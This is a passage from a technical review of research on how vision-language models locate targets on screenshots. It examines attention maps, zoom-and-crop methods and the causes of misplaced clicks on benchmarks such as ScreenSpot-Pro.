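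It is also unclear which layer shows where the model "looked". It looked at the target in 69.0% of cases if judged by layers 19 to 23, but in only 14.0% if judged by the last layer. The paper interprets this drop as a loss of evidence on the way to the answer.

Correct clicks don't seem to depend on attention in the last layer. The top region in that layer includes the target in 14.0% of cases, while the model clicks correctly in about half. So in at least 36% of all cases, or more than two thirds of the correct clicks, the model clicked correctly even though that region missed the target. Attention to the target may drop in the last layer because earlier layers have already copied the necessary information to other tokens. The measurement also covers only attention from the instruction tokens. The coordinate tokens come later and can attend to the image directly.

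### Forcing attention onto the region

High attention on the target could also be a side effect that has no influence on the click. InnerZoom tests this by changing the scores that determine the model's attention weights, adding 5.5 for every visual token in the selected region and subtracting 5.5 for every other visual token. Because the weights depend on the exponential of the scores, this multiplies the ratio of a token's weight inside the region to one outside it by $e^{11}$, or about 60,000. A region that had 1% of the attention on the image would end up with 99.8%.

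Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, by up to 2.2 points. As a control, the team gave the same boost to an equal number of random visual tokens. This helped little and in some cases lowered accuracy by up to 1.1 points. *One Forward Beats Two* concludes that the attended region causally influences the click.

The comparison supports that conclusion, but the influence looks small. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the model's accuracy is 40.4 points lower than its top-five containment rate, and a 2.2-point gain would close about a twentieth of that gap. The test may understate the possible effect, because the team boosted the region that the model's attention had selected rather than the target's true location. When that region was wrong, the boost pushed the model further towards the wrong place. Boosting the tokens on the true target would better indicate how much accuracy the model loses by not using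 what it attends to.

The control is also imperfect because the selected tokens form a connected patch, while the random tokens are scattered across the screen. Boosting a random patch of the same size and shape would be a closer match, since it would show the model an equally coherent part of the interface.

Boosting random tokens did surprisingly little harm, lowering the score by at most 1.1 points. If the boost had cut the model off from the rest of the screenshot, most clicks should have failed. The small loss suggests that the information needed for the click reached the answer in other ways, perhaps through layers that the boost didn't change, though the paper doesn't state which layers it changed. Attention weights in a few layers may therefore be a poor guide to what the model is using.

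Zooming in on a crop for a second pass helps Qwen3-VL-4B much more than the boost does, raising its score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 53.1% to 63.1%. The boost can only redistribute attention among the existing visual tokens, while a crop spreads the target over more tokens, so the extra 7.8 points or more may come from better detail. On UI-Vision, zooming adds only 2.0 points, although the top five regions covered the target in 85.1% of cases. If most of these misses had been slightly misplaced clicks on the right element, zooming should have corrected more of them. It seems more likely that the model confused candidate regions, or elements within the same region.

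### Before and after the first coordinate

Following a model's attention as it writes its answer can also show when it locates the target. Chauhan and Ilyasov (2026) did this in *Decoupling What from Where* with versions of Qwen2-VL-2B that they had trained on 1,200 steps from Android phones. One version received only the screenshot and the user's goal. Two others also received the type of action, such as a click or a scroll, as a learned vector. The researchers measured how much of the attention on the image fell within a tenth of the screen from the target. They did this for 120 screens, using one layer three quarters of the way through the model and averaging over that layer's heads.

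| Next thing the model has to write | Without the action type | With the action type (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket | 3.8% | 3.8–4.0% |
| x | – | 3.8–3.9% |
| y | 11.7% | 9.5–11.1% |

If attention were spread evenly over the image, 2.6% of it would fall this close to the target. The actual share is only about one and a half times that before x is known, and roughly four times that afterward.

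Chauhan and Ilyasov supplied the correct x in these measurements. When each version used its own x, the share of attention near the target was still 8.5% to 9.2%, and they conclude that this attention isn't an artefact of the supplied number. But it could still come from x alone. If the model attended evenly to a vertical strip around x that was a fifth of the screen wide, a circle around the target with a radius of a tenth of the screen would cover about 16% of that strip, or somewhat less near the edges. The model would then place more attention near the target than it did in the experiment, even with no information about the target's height.

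The results also show that attention near the target is a poor predictor of a correct click. The version without the action type had the highest share at the last position (11.7%), but only 25.8% of its predictions fell within a tenth of the screen from the target. One of the versions with the action type had a slightly lower share (11.1%), yet 35.8% of its predictions were that close.

The 4% before x is a share of attention, whereas GTA1's 79.5% is how often the crops selected by its instruction tokens include the target. A handful of tokens on the target can rank among the 100 highest, as MVP requires, while holding only a few percent of the total attention, so a model can have a high containment rate without concentrating its attention on the target. The models also differ, which may explain some of the gap. Chauhan and Ilyasov's is smaller and much less accurate, and they trained it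 once for this measurement.

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Before Decoding?*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion from *One Forward Beats Two*. They argue that the model settles on an element before it writes any coordinates, and that it rarely recovers if this choice is wrong. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro and averaged its attention over all layers, first at the last token of the prompt and then at each token of the answer. From the weight $a_t(i)$ on each visual token at step $t$ and the token's position $\mathbf{p}_i$, they computed the centre of the attention and its distance from the centre of the target $\mathbf{g}$, as a share of the screen's diagonal $D$:

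$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_t = \sum_i a_t(i)\,\mathbf{p}_i, \qquad d_t = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_t - \mathbf{g} \rVert}{D}$$

At the end of the prompt, the model's attention is scattered over several candidate regions. It contracts sharply when the model writes its first token. The centre of attention then settles near the target in cases that end with a correct click, but when the click is wrong, it stays much farther away until the answer is complete.

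This is good evidence that attention and clicks tend to agree, but weaker evidence about where the error began. The centre of attention can be misleading when attention is scattered. If half of it is on the export icon at the bottom right and half on the File menu at the top left, the centre is in the middle of the screen, near neither of them. This problem is worst at the prompt stage, where the paper locates the error. According to the paper, the two groups of cases diverge only after the first token of the answer. Once the model has written a wrong x-coordinate, attention that merely follows the digits would also stay far from the target.

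Lin and colleagues also tried to correct the choice before the model starts its answer. Their method, Re-Prefill, processes the screenshot and the instruction a second time, adding as input the visual tokens that received high attention the first time. It raises the accuracy of four models on ScreenSpot-Pro by 2.1 to 4.3 points. Re-Prefill keeps every token whose attention is among the top 20% of all values in at least a tenth of the layers, so it must keep at least a ninth of the image. Because the selection is this broad, the gain doesn't require the model to have pinpointed the target the first time.

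The two papers' measurements are compatible, even though their conclusions differ. In both, a Qwen3-VL model narrows the screen to several candidates before it answers, and the target is often among them. If the model then picks the wrong candidate, the miss would count as a readout failure if the target can be in any of the top five regions, but as an attention failure if it must be in the final region.

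### A test for each miss

A crop placed on the true target avoids some of these problems, because it shows what would have happened if the model had chosen the right region. *AdaGround* reports such a test on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model missed 787 targets in a single pass. A square crop centred on the correct target fixed 287 of these misses but turned 50 correct clicks into misses. By these figures, a perfect region selector would raise accuracy from 50% to 65%.

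In the other 500 misses (64%), the model may also have attended to the wrong place, but choosing the right region wasn't enough to correct the click. We can't attribute all 287 corrected misses to attention either, because the crop also enlarged the target, and almost any change to the image corrects some misses. The empty border, for example, corrected about 15% of GTA1's misses.

When the method had to place its own 4× crops, 618 failures remained. The crop included the target in 322 of them and left it out in 296. Unlike the totals for GTA1, these figures give a count for each case, but they describe failures after the zoom and don't show where the model's attention was when it first missed.

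To sort the original misses, an experimenter would have to record which region the model attended to and how a correctly placed crop affected its click, using the same model and screenshots for both.

| | Crop on the true target corrects the miss | Crop on the true target doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Attended region included the target | The model had the region and needed a closer look | Recognition failure, or a click that is still misplaced |
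| Attended region left the target out | Attention failure that a better region would solve | Wrong region, and the right one wouldn't have been enough |

The test would need a single region of fixed size, for example 1280×720 pixels, since several regions would make it too easy to include the target. The experimenter should choose the layer and heads using other screenshots, and read the attention before the model writes its first digit. Random regions of the same size would give a baseline for how often a region includes the target by chance. A second baseline could use the attention for a different instruction on the same screenshot, because some parts of a screen may attract attention whatever the user asks for.

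The crop around the true target should be the same size as the attended region. The target shouldn't always be in the middle, because a model that tends to click near the centre would score hits without recognising anything. Testing several slightly shifted versions of each crop would help to distinguish lasting corrections from clicks that merely moved. The experimenter should also test the crops at their original size. If a crop corrects a miss at that size, removing the rest of the screen was enough. If the crop corrects the miss only when enlarged, that suggests the model lacked detail.

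The photograph experiment needed a similar check because each crop both showed the model where the text was and enlarged it. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues found that these crops raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.8% to 75.6% for the smallest text but only from 69.2% to 71.7% for the largest. GPT-4o still got about a quarter of the questions about the smallest text wrong, even with the answer enlarged.

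A model's answers about whether a region contains the target aren't reliable enough to replace reading its attention, although asking would be simpler. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) tested this with GUI-Cursor, whose crops leave out the target in about 10.3% of cases. The model correctly reported a missing target in 31% of those cases, but it also reported one in 20% of the cases where the target was present. In 1,000 cases, that would give about 32 correct reports and 179 false ones.

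Misses are easier to sort in some newer models, which explicitly choose a location before they choose a pixel. *PixelOne* (2026) describes one such model and divides its misses into three groups. In a distant error, the selected visual token is more than one grid step from the nearest correct token. In an adjacent error, it is exactly one step away. In a pixel error, the model selects a correct token but the click still lands outside the target. This sorting doesn't depend on interpreting attention, because the model uses the selected token to produce its click. The results may not apply to models that write coordinates as text, because those models don't explicitly choose a location first.

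Moving the target to another part of the screen could also help locate the error. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) shifts ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots so that whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The icon and the instruction stay the same, but the target moves into or out of "blind zones", areas where a particular model often fails. Across five models, accuracy is on average 11.3 points lower inside these zones than outside. Recording attention in both positions would show whether the model stops attending to the target in a blind zone, or still attends to it but clicks elsewhere.

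## When does attention go to the wrong place?

If a crop leaves out the target, the second pass can only click on something else. Judging by the attention of the instruction tokens, this could happen in up to 41% of GTA1's original misses on ScreenSpot-Pro. Vague instructions, look-alike icons and visual tokens that draw attention regardless of the instruction can all cause such crops. If a method zooms in several times, one bad crop can lead to more.

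### Instructions that don't describe the target

Attention can go to the wrong place when an instruction names a goal instead of the element to click. Liu and colleagues give the example of "clear the search". The correct target is the small × beside the search box, but "clear" could also suggest a recycle bin elsewhere on the screen. For this reason, ZoomUI has the model look at the full screenshot and rewrite the instruction before it uses attention to crop. For example, "take a screenshot" becomes "a gray camera icon".

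A prompt alone can produce such a description, but ZoomUI also tunes it. It appends six adjustable vectors $v$ to the model's input and changes them over five steps of gradient ascent, while the model's own weights stay the same. Each step aims to raise the average log-probability of the $M$ tokens $y_t$ in the description:

$$J(v) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\log P(y_t \mid \text{screenshot},\, \text{prompt},\, v,\, y_{<t})$$

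The tuning makes the model more confident in its description, whether or not the description is right. If the model takes "clear" to mean the recycle bin, the tuning may only strengthen that mistake.

The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro with and without each part of the method.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 16.1% | 26.8% |
| Rewriting, no zoom | 16.9% | 20.4% |
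| Zoom, no rewriting | 15.5% | 44.9% |
| Zoom, rewriting by prompt alone | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| Zoom, rewriting with tuned vectors | 40.2% | 52.2% |

(The paper also gives 52.8% for the full 7B system. Its scores for the separate categories, weighted by the number of items in each, come to 52.2%, so that is probably the right figure.)

For the 3B model, neither zooming nor rewriting the instruction helps by itself, but together they add 24 points. The 7B model gains 18 points from zooming alone and another 7 when it also rewrites. One explanation is that the larger model's attention usually finds the right region from the original wording, while the smaller model's doesn't. If the 3B model's crops had mostly contained the target, zooming alone should have helped it too.

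But Liu and colleagues don't report how often the crops contained the target, and the result has another possible explanation. ZoomUI uses the description for the final click as well as for the crops. The 3B model may already have had the target in its crops and needed the description to recognise it. Rewriting without zoom would then have failed because the target was too small on the full screenshot for the model to match it to any description.

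A description can also help without changing the region. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to choose a crop and another to click in it. It rewrites the instruction only after choosing the crop, which raises accuracy on the same crops from 65.6% to 70.8%.

ZoomUI's results on UI-Vision also count against the idea that the small model's attention depends on rewriting the instruction. The 3B model scores 18.5% with the full method, 17.4% without rewriting and 12.5% without zoom, so zooming clearly helps but rewriting makes little difference. Rewriting adds only 1.4 points even for functional instructions, which describe what an element does rather than how it looks. One guess is that vague instructions may mislead the model mainly on very large screens, since UI-Vision's screenshots generally have lower resolution. Measuring the containment rate for each version of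 the instruction would be a better test.

In the 7B results, weighted across categories, rewriting raises accuracy on text targets from about 53% to 66% but lowers accuracy on icons from about 31% to 30%. This is surprising because icons have no label to match, so a visual description should help most with them. The description may help mainly by spelling out the words that appear on the target.

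Rewriting the instruction can also reduce accuracy. Kwak and colleagues describe how "Save the document" might be rewritten as an instruction to click the button labelled "Save". The clicking model then looks for the word and misses a floppy-disk icon that it would have found from the original instruction. A similar problem could explain why the 7B model scores 6.4 points below its plain score when rewriting is used without zoom. But the plain score may come from a different set-up, because on UI-Vision the plain 7B model is listed at 0.9% and rewriting without zoom at 17.5%, a jump that rewriting alone is unlikely to explain.

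### Naming the object first

Research on photographs offers a better way to separate the two explanations. In *AdaFocus*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined cases where ViCrop, which crops photographs by relative attention, chose a bad crop. For a question about a ladder and a wagon, the attention covered only the ladder. For a question about a child, it drifted to an adult who took up more of the picture. They also found that attention tends to merge people who stand close together into one region, which makes them hard to count.

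The paper's method, AdaFocus, has the model name the objects in the question, then asks it a question such as "where is the child". It uses the attention from the words naming that object to find the object's region in the image. If there are several objects, it finds a region for each and draws one box around them all. The model then answers the original question using both the photograph and the crop. Naming the object can therefore help only by changing the crop or by changing whether the method crops. The comparison below removes the second possibility by cropping every image.

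| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 75.9% | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Crop from the whole question (ViCrop) | 75.9% | 66.4% | 64.9% |
| Crop from the named objects (AdaFocus) | 85.9% | 72.5% | 70.0% |

This is the same small model that ZoomUI uses. In two of the three columns, as on ScreenSpot-Pro, cropping doesn't help until the model has a clearer description of what to find. Here the improvement has to come from a better crop, which makes it more plausible that ZoomUI's descriptions also improve the attention. But the two photograph methods differ in other ways, including how they choose the window size, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

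As in the ladder example, an instruction for a screen can name a landmark as well as a target, such as "Click the button to the right of the search box." The landmark is often easier to see. If attention settles on the search box, a crop around it will probably include a button right next to it, but may leave out one at the other end of the toolbar. ZoomUI-7B scores 33.3% on UI-Vision's basic instructions and 14.0% on its spatial ones. The scores don't show whether the model missed spatial targets because its attention went to the wrong place or because its final choice was wrong.

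### Icons that look alike

A better description doesn't help much if several elements fit it. RankGround uses a separate ranker to choose one of nine tiles, and Fan and colleagues report that it picks a tile without the target for 19.9% of icons and 5.5% of text targets. They trained the ranker for this task, so its errors aren't direct evidence of where a grounding model's attention goes, but they do come only from choosing a region, before any click.

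The ranker does worst in Origin, a program for scientific graphs, where it picks the wrong tile in 26 of 62 cases (41.9%). The next worst category, common Windows tasks, has an error rate of 21.0%. Origin makes up 4% of the benchmark but about one in seven of the ranker's errors. Its toolbars contain many chart icons with similar shapes, and little text on the screen matches an instruction such as "plot candlestick chart".

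Target size may be part of the problem, since the median icon in ScreenSpot-Pro measures about 26×24 pixels and the median text target 111×25. But size can't easily explain the results on UI-Vision, where targets fill about twice as much of the screenshot and the ranker still finds the right tile only 78.7% of the time, compared with 88.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Icons outnumber text targets by more than three to one in the UI-Vision sample, which is consistent with icons being hard to locate for reasons beyond their size. The two benchmarks also word their instructions differently, so this is not a clean comparison.

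In most of the ranker's errors, the two best scores were close. They differed by less than 0.05 in 54.6% of the errors and by more than 0.2 in only 7.5%. In one case from Blender, a 3D graphics program, several tiles contained plausible matches and the top two scores were 0.001 apart. In a case from Origin, no tile scored above 0.42. The ranker often narrowed the screen to a few candidates and then picked the wrong one, much as Qwen3-VL's attention does before the model answers.

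Look-alikes can cause a bad crop when they are too far apart to fit in it together. A layers panel might have twenty identical eye icons, one for each layer. A crop that covers the panel includes all of them, so the target is still in view, although it is hard to pick out in the second pass. If two documents are open side by side, each with its own layers panel, a small crop can't include both panels. A model with equal attention on both would lose the target half the time.

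### Attention that has little to do with the instruction

Some visual tokens get high attention weights whatever the user asks. Many papers call these tokens attention sinks, and they are the registers that ViCrop is designed to cancel out. *Addressing Exacerbated Attention Sink for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) gives plain background as an example. Professional software often has a lot of plain background, such as the empty part of a canvas.

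*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing visual sinks left a model's answers unchanged, but the visual token with the highest attention weight was then on the target far more often. If the sinks are left in, software that uses the attention map to choose a crop would be more likely to crop the wrong area.

Attention sinks make it harder to tell whether misplaced attention caused a wrong click. Suppose the query token has its highest weight on a sink in a blank patch of canvas, so the crop leaves out the export icon. If the model also clicks the wrong place, the case counts as an attention failure, even though the blank patch may not have affected the click. The model could have had enough information about the icon through its other attention weights and still misplaced the click. Removing the sinks would show whether the crop moves to the icon.

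ZoomUI's results may include many cases of this kind. Its 7B system scored 18.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it used the attention from before the answer, and 52.8% when it used the attention at the coordinates. On OSWorld-G, the scores were 10.2% and 54.2%. The plain model scored 26.8% and 31.4% on the two benchmarks, so zooming into the crops chosen using attention from before the answer was worse than not zooming at all.

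Liu and colleagues suggest that this early attention drifts to the top left corner because the model processes the visual tokens starting there, and its attention stays on the first ones by default until it begins to answer. They conclude that the model hasn't yet located the target. But an attention sink in the corner would produce the same crops even if the model had already located the target, as long as the corner's weights were higher than the target's. ZoomUI takes the maximum over all heads, which makes this more likely.

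### Fixation on one spot

In the cases above, the map is ambiguous or misleading, but a model can also keep choosing the same wrong place with high confidence. Kwak and colleagues saw this in MEGA-GUI, where Gemini 2.5 Pro searches for the region and UI-TARS-72B makes the final click.

At each step of the search, Gemini clicks on the current region, and the software trims 10% from the sides farthest from the click. The search stops when the region is about 1,000 pixels across, or when three clicks in a row fall within 50 pixels of one another. If Gemini gives a point outside the region, the software expands the region by 5%, on the assumption that the target isn't there. After five such errors, it trims the region anyway.

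On dense screens with many similar elements, such as a layers panel, Gemini sometimes returns the same wrong coordinates again and again. Zooming out is meant to correct such mistakes, but repeated errors can use up the limit of five before the search recovers. Kwak and colleagues call this repetition attentional fixation. They infer it from the coordinates because Gemini's attention weights aren't public, so the cause may be a fixed preference in the output rather than in the attention.

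The search also doesn't zoom out after a wrong click inside the region, and three such clicks close together end it as if it had succeeded. Stable clicks are normally a good sign because correct clicks tend to agree, but a model fixated on the wrong element clicks just as consistently. Voting over several views wouldn't help, since every vote would go to that same element.

Letting the search zoom out still helps overall. In twelve comparisons with different models and settings, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 1.1 to 4.4 points higher than with a search that could only zoom in, and 2.2 points higher on average.

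### How one bad crop leads to the next

A search that can only zoom in can't recover a target that an earlier crop left out. Suppose ZoomUI's first crop for "export the layer" covers the File menu and leaves out the layers panel. In the second round, the model spreads its attention over what remains, and some window always has the highest attention sum, even if the crop doesn't contain the target. The menu's own export command is now probably the best match, so the third round enlarges the wrong command further.

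ZoomUI's accuracy peaks at three rounds, and Liu and colleagues attribute the decline after that to crops that cut out the target or its surroundings. They also found that a 512-pixel window didn't reliably improve on a 784-pixel one. The smaller window enlarges the target more, but is more likely to miss it when the attention is slightly off.

MEGA-GUI's results show that the size of each cut can matter more than the number of cuts, so fewer rounds are not necessarily safer. The table gives the average number of steps and the containment rate for Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro.

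| Trimmed at each step | Steps | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2 | 89.7% |
| 20% | 8.3 | 86.3% |
| 30% | 6.6 | 81.3% |

When each cut is small, a bad click removes little of the screen, and a better click at the next step can still move the search towards the target. ZoomUI's first cut is much larger, keeping only about 7% of the area of a 4K screen. The effect of cut size depends on the model, though, since the containment rate for Qwen2.5-VL-72B stays between 84% and 85% at all three settings.

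Which sides the software trims also matters. Gemini's containment rate is 89.7% when the software trims only the sides farthest from the click, and 81.7% when it trims all sides equally. An off-centre target near the click is less likely to fall outside the region if the software leaves the nearest edges alone.

Gemini's search takes longer and loses the target more often on large screens. It averages 8.4 steps and loses the target in 5% of cases on screenshots of up to about four megapixels, compared with 17.8 steps and 20% on screenshots in 4K or higher. The number of steps roughly doubles but the losses almost quadruple, so the average step must also be more likely to lose the target. That makes sense, because the target is harder to see in the early steps, when the region is still large.

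MVP chooses several crops at once, so no crop depends on an earlier one. If each crop includes the target 80% of the time, three successive rounds keep it only 51% of the time ($0.8^3$). Four separate crops of the full screenshot would include it at least once in 99.8% of cases ($1 - 0.2^4$) if their errors were independent. If all four showed nearly the same region, they would include it in only about 80% of cases, which is still much better than 51%. MVP's crops are somewhere between these extremes because they all come from one attention map. MVP's vote also includes the click from the full screenshot, so a correct first click may still win when the crops are bad.

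In RankGround, the top five tiles include the target in about 98% of cases, so a wider choice of crops could recover targets that the top tile misses. But extra tiles also lead to more wrong clicks. Even when Fan and colleagues added tiles only if the clicking model's confidence was low, UI-Venus-1.5-8B scored 68.4%, compared with 71.0% when it always used the top tile.

MVP's four crops may still all show the same wrong region. Suppose the target is in the layers panel, but 55 of the 100 visual tokens with the highest attention lie around the File menu and only 45 lie in the panel. Crops around the menu then contain more of these tokens, so all four may end up there. AdaFocus has a rule for counting people that could prevent this. It discards one of two boxes if their overlap is more than half of the total area they cover, which leaves room for boxes elsewhere.

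With such a rule, two of MVP's crops might show the File menu and two the layers panel. If the model clicked the export command in each crop, the vote would be tied two to two, unless the click from the full screenshot broke the tie. MVP resolves ties in favour of the crops with more high-attention tokens, so it would still choose the File menu.

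## When does a correct region still end in a wrong click?

A crop that contains the target can still end in a wrong click. In at least 13.2% of cases, GTA1 missed on every crop even though it had an enlarged view of the target. The model might click just beside the right icon or pick a similar one. Or the crop might cut off something the model needs, such as the title that distinguishes a layers panel from a similar one next to it. A containment rate counts the crop as a success in all three cases.

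A click's distance from the target doesn't distinguish these causes well, since a click on the next icon may land only a few pixels farther away than a click in the gap. But most misses that remain after a zoom aren't near misses. In *GUI-AIMA*'s tests, only 6% of the misses left after twofold enlargement landed within one visual token of the target's box. In some of the paper's failure cases, the model finds the right toolbar but misreads the icon.

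### Hiding parts of the screen

In *BAMI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of misses with an attribution method called Masked Prediction Distribution. It covers random parts of the screenshot, runs the model and records its prediction. After 300 runs, which take about 20 minutes, a heatmap shows where the predictions cluster. They applied it to 50 misses on ScreenSpot-Pro by TianXi-Action-7B, a model built for interfaces.

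| Type of error | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity bias | Similar regions or misleading words draw the model away | 27 (54%) |
| Precision bias | The model finds the target but clicks consistently to one side | 10 (20%) |
| Knowledge gap | The model doesn't recognise the target | 7 (14%) |
| Other | No clear pattern | 6 (12%) |

Confusion between elements therefore seems to cause more misses than poor aim. But with only 50 cases, the true share could be about 40% to 67% for ambiguity errors and 11% to 33% for precision errors. The ambiguity group can also include look-alikes in distant parts of the screen, so the 54% doesn't show how many misses would persist on a crop around the target. Even an empty border can move a click a long way, so some of the extra hot spots in a heatmap may come from instability rather than confusion between two elements.

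The paper traces both biases to the way models write coordinates. Training penalises wrong digits regardless of how far they move the click. If the correct x is 789, 189 has one wrong digit and 801 has three, but 189 is 600 pixels off and 801 only 12. This could explain why some clicks land far away, but not why they land on a look-alike, because a wrong first digit would move the click to whatever happens to be 600 pixels to the left. For precision errors, the paper points out that the models can only write whole-number coordinates. That can't explain much either, because the errors it describes are tens or even hundreds of pixels.

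BAMI, the method built on this analysis, has a remedy for each bias:

1. The grounding model predicts a box. The software covers that box and runs the model again, which produces two or three separate candidates.
2. A second model, such as GPT-5, picks the best candidate. Its prompt tells it to consider what each element does, to compare it with common interface patterns and to prefer interactive elements to plain text.
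3. The software crops the screenshot around the chosen box, keeping 50% to 70% of it, and goes through the steps once more.

TianXi-Action-7B scores 51.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro without the method, 55.2% with only the crops, 54.3% with only the choice between candidates, and 57.8% with both. The separate gains of 3.3 and 2.4 points add up to 5.7, close to the combined gain of 5.9, so the two remedies seem to correct mostly different misses. With GTA1, by contrast, voting and enlargement corrected many of the same misses.

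Choosing between candidates corrects only a small share of ambiguity errors. If these errors make up 54% of TianXi's misses, they lower its accuracy by 26 points, and choosing between candidates recovers 2.4 of those points. The target may often be missing from the candidates, or the second model may confuse the same icons. A strong second model helps. With Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash in place of GPT-5, the full method scores 55.3%, no better than the crops alone. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained for the task reaches 56.2%. Part of BAMI's gain therefore probably comes from GPT-5's knowledge of software.

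### Clicking the landmark

When an instruction describes the target by its position relative to a landmark, the model may find the landmark and click that instead. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested this with 497 pairs of instructions. The two instructions in a pair share a screenshot and a landmark, but one might ask for the element above the landmark and the other for the element below it. A model that ignores the relation can get at most one of them right.

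One pair of instructions asks for the elements above and below a landmark, "the replace". Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each clicked almost the same point for both instructions, so they hit the lower element by luck and missed the upper one. Clicks on or near the landmark make up 28% of Opus's misses and 21% of GPT-5's. These figures count any miss within one diagonal of the landmark's box, so they may include some clicks that the model aimed at a neighbour on a dense toolbar.

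Many misses are unrelated to the wording. Across 19 models, 83% of clicks for "left" and "right" and 79% of those for "above" and "below" hit neither of the two candidate elements. Clicks that did hit a candidate hit the correct one about 90% of the time. Models therefore do respond to these words, at least when they click accurately enough to reach a candidate.

Jahin and Parvez also marked the two candidates with numbers and asked for a number instead of a click. GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, so it can usually make the choice once it knows the options. OS-Atlas-7B rose from 10% to 52% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 22% to 57%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing between two marks.

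Zooming seems to help with spatial instructions, even though a larger image doesn't make the meaning of "above" any clearer. In tests by Jiang and colleagues on UI-Vision, ZoomClick raised UI-Venus-72B from 23.7% to 31.7% on spatial instructions and from 45.6% to 50.2% on basic ones. UI-Venus-7B gained 8.3 points on spatial instructions with either ZoomClick or UI-Zoomer. A closer view may help the model find the landmark or hit a small element next to it. But UI-Venus-72B still misses more than two thirds of the spatial targets after zooming, and magnification doesn't correct the error if the model finds the landmark and clicks on it instead of the target.

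Some misplaced clicks come from the software around the model. Jahin and Parvez found that the services behind several closed models shrink large screenshots and return coordinates for the shrunken version. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this affected about 1,500 of GPT-5's 1,581 clicks and 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Unless the experimenter scales the coordinates back up, a model that found the right element will appear to click somewhere else.

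### When the crop removes too much

Suppose the layers panel and the panel beside it each have a bin icon at the bottom, and the instruction is "delete the layer". A tight crop around either bin shows the icon clearly but leaves out the panel title that distinguishes it from the other, and magnifying the crop doesn't bring the title back.

Clicks near the edge of the screen can help test how much the surroundings matter. A crop centred on such a click would extend beyond the screenshot, so the software can shift the crop inwards at full size, clip off the part outside the screen, or shrink the crop around the click until it fits. Shrinking discards the most context, because a click 100 pixels from the right edge gets a crop only 200 pixels wide. The table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, with the first two columns from Jiang and colleagues and the third from Tang and colleagues.

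| | Qwen3-VL-32B, ZoomClick | UI-Venus-72B, ZoomClick | UI-Venus-7B, UI-Zoomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 72.1% | 73.0% | 61.8% |
| Clip | 69.6% | 72.8% | 60.3% |
| Shrink | 63.6% | 70.4% | 58.5% |

Shrinking the crop lowers accuracy in every column, although it gives the model the closest view. The general-purpose Qwen model loses 8.5 points and the two interface models lose about three each, which fits the earlier finding that general models depend more on the surroundings. Lost context may not be the only cause, because a small crop around an inaccurate first click may also leave out the target.

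BAMI's crops show a similar limit. Zooming helps TianXi-Action-7B noticeably when each crop keeps more than about 40% of the previous image, but helps less when the crop is tighter. Two rounds of zooming are enough, and further rounds lower the score. The crop's shape also matters. UI-Zoomer scores 61.8% when crops must be square and 60.6% when they can be any shape. Tang and colleagues attribute the lower score to long, narrow crops that distort how the model perceives the layout.

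### Correct clicks that zooming spoils

Zooming in every time can lower accuracy on easier screens. The model that Pei and colleagues trained scores 94.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 in one pass but 91.6% if it always zooms in. Tang and colleagues report a larger drop for DiMo-GUI, an earlier method that crops repeatedly. On the same benchmark, accuracy falls from 81.8% to 77.2%, and the run takes eleven times as long.

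Pei and colleagues suggest that zooming into a low-resolution image loses further information. Any loss must come mainly from the missing surroundings, since enlarging a crop doesn't remove detail from it. But zooming could lower the score even if it were no more harmful on these screens than on high-resolution ones, because there are few wrong clicks to correct. On ScreenSpot-Pro, *GUI-AIMA*'s second pass with twofold enlargement spoiled 4.4% of the correct clicks (33 of 744) and corrected 26% of the wrong ones (215 of 837). On ScreenSpot-v2, Pei and colleagues' model starts with about 1,200 correct clicks and only 72 wrong ones. At the same rates, zooming would spoil about 53 clicks and correct about 19, and the net loss of 34 is almost exactly the drop they measured.

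The close match is partly luck, since the models differ. The calculation still shows why zooming stops paying as a model improves. If $a$ is the share of correct clicks in the first pass, always zooming in raises accuracy only as long as

$$0.26\,(1-a) > 0.044\,a,$$

which holds up to an accuracy of about 85%. Beyond that point, there are too few misses left to make up for the correct clicks that zooming spoils.

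Jiang and colleagues built the GUIZoom-Bench benchmark to find which cases zooming helps and which it harms. They ran UI-Venus-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro for four steps, each on a closer view, and sorted the cases by when the model first hit the target and whether it kept hitting it. The table uses the number of cases that fits the percentages in the paper.

| Category | UI-Venus-72B's clicks | Cases |
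|---|---|---|
| Easy, normal | Right from the start and throughout | 928 |
| Easy, mislead | Right at first, wrong after zooming | 42 |
| Hard, normal | Wrong at first, right after zooming | 217 |
| Hard, mislead | Right after some zooming, then wrong again | 37 |
| Hardest | Never right | 357 |

The model hit 970 targets at the first step but missed 42 of them (4.3%) after zooming, nearly the same rate as in *GUI-AIMA*. Zooming also produced 217 lasting corrections, about five for every hit it turned into a miss.

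The paper attributes the "mislead" cases to distractors that stand out more once their surroundings are removed, and argues that models trained on interfaces are especially vulnerable to them. Its main example is UI-Venus-7B, whose accuracy on the hard mislead group drops from 35.1% to 29.7%. But the group has only 37 cases, so this is a drop from 13 correct clicks to 11. The text also describes the drop as occurring between the first step and the fourth, but the paper's table gives 18.9% for the first step, so accuracy rises between those steps.

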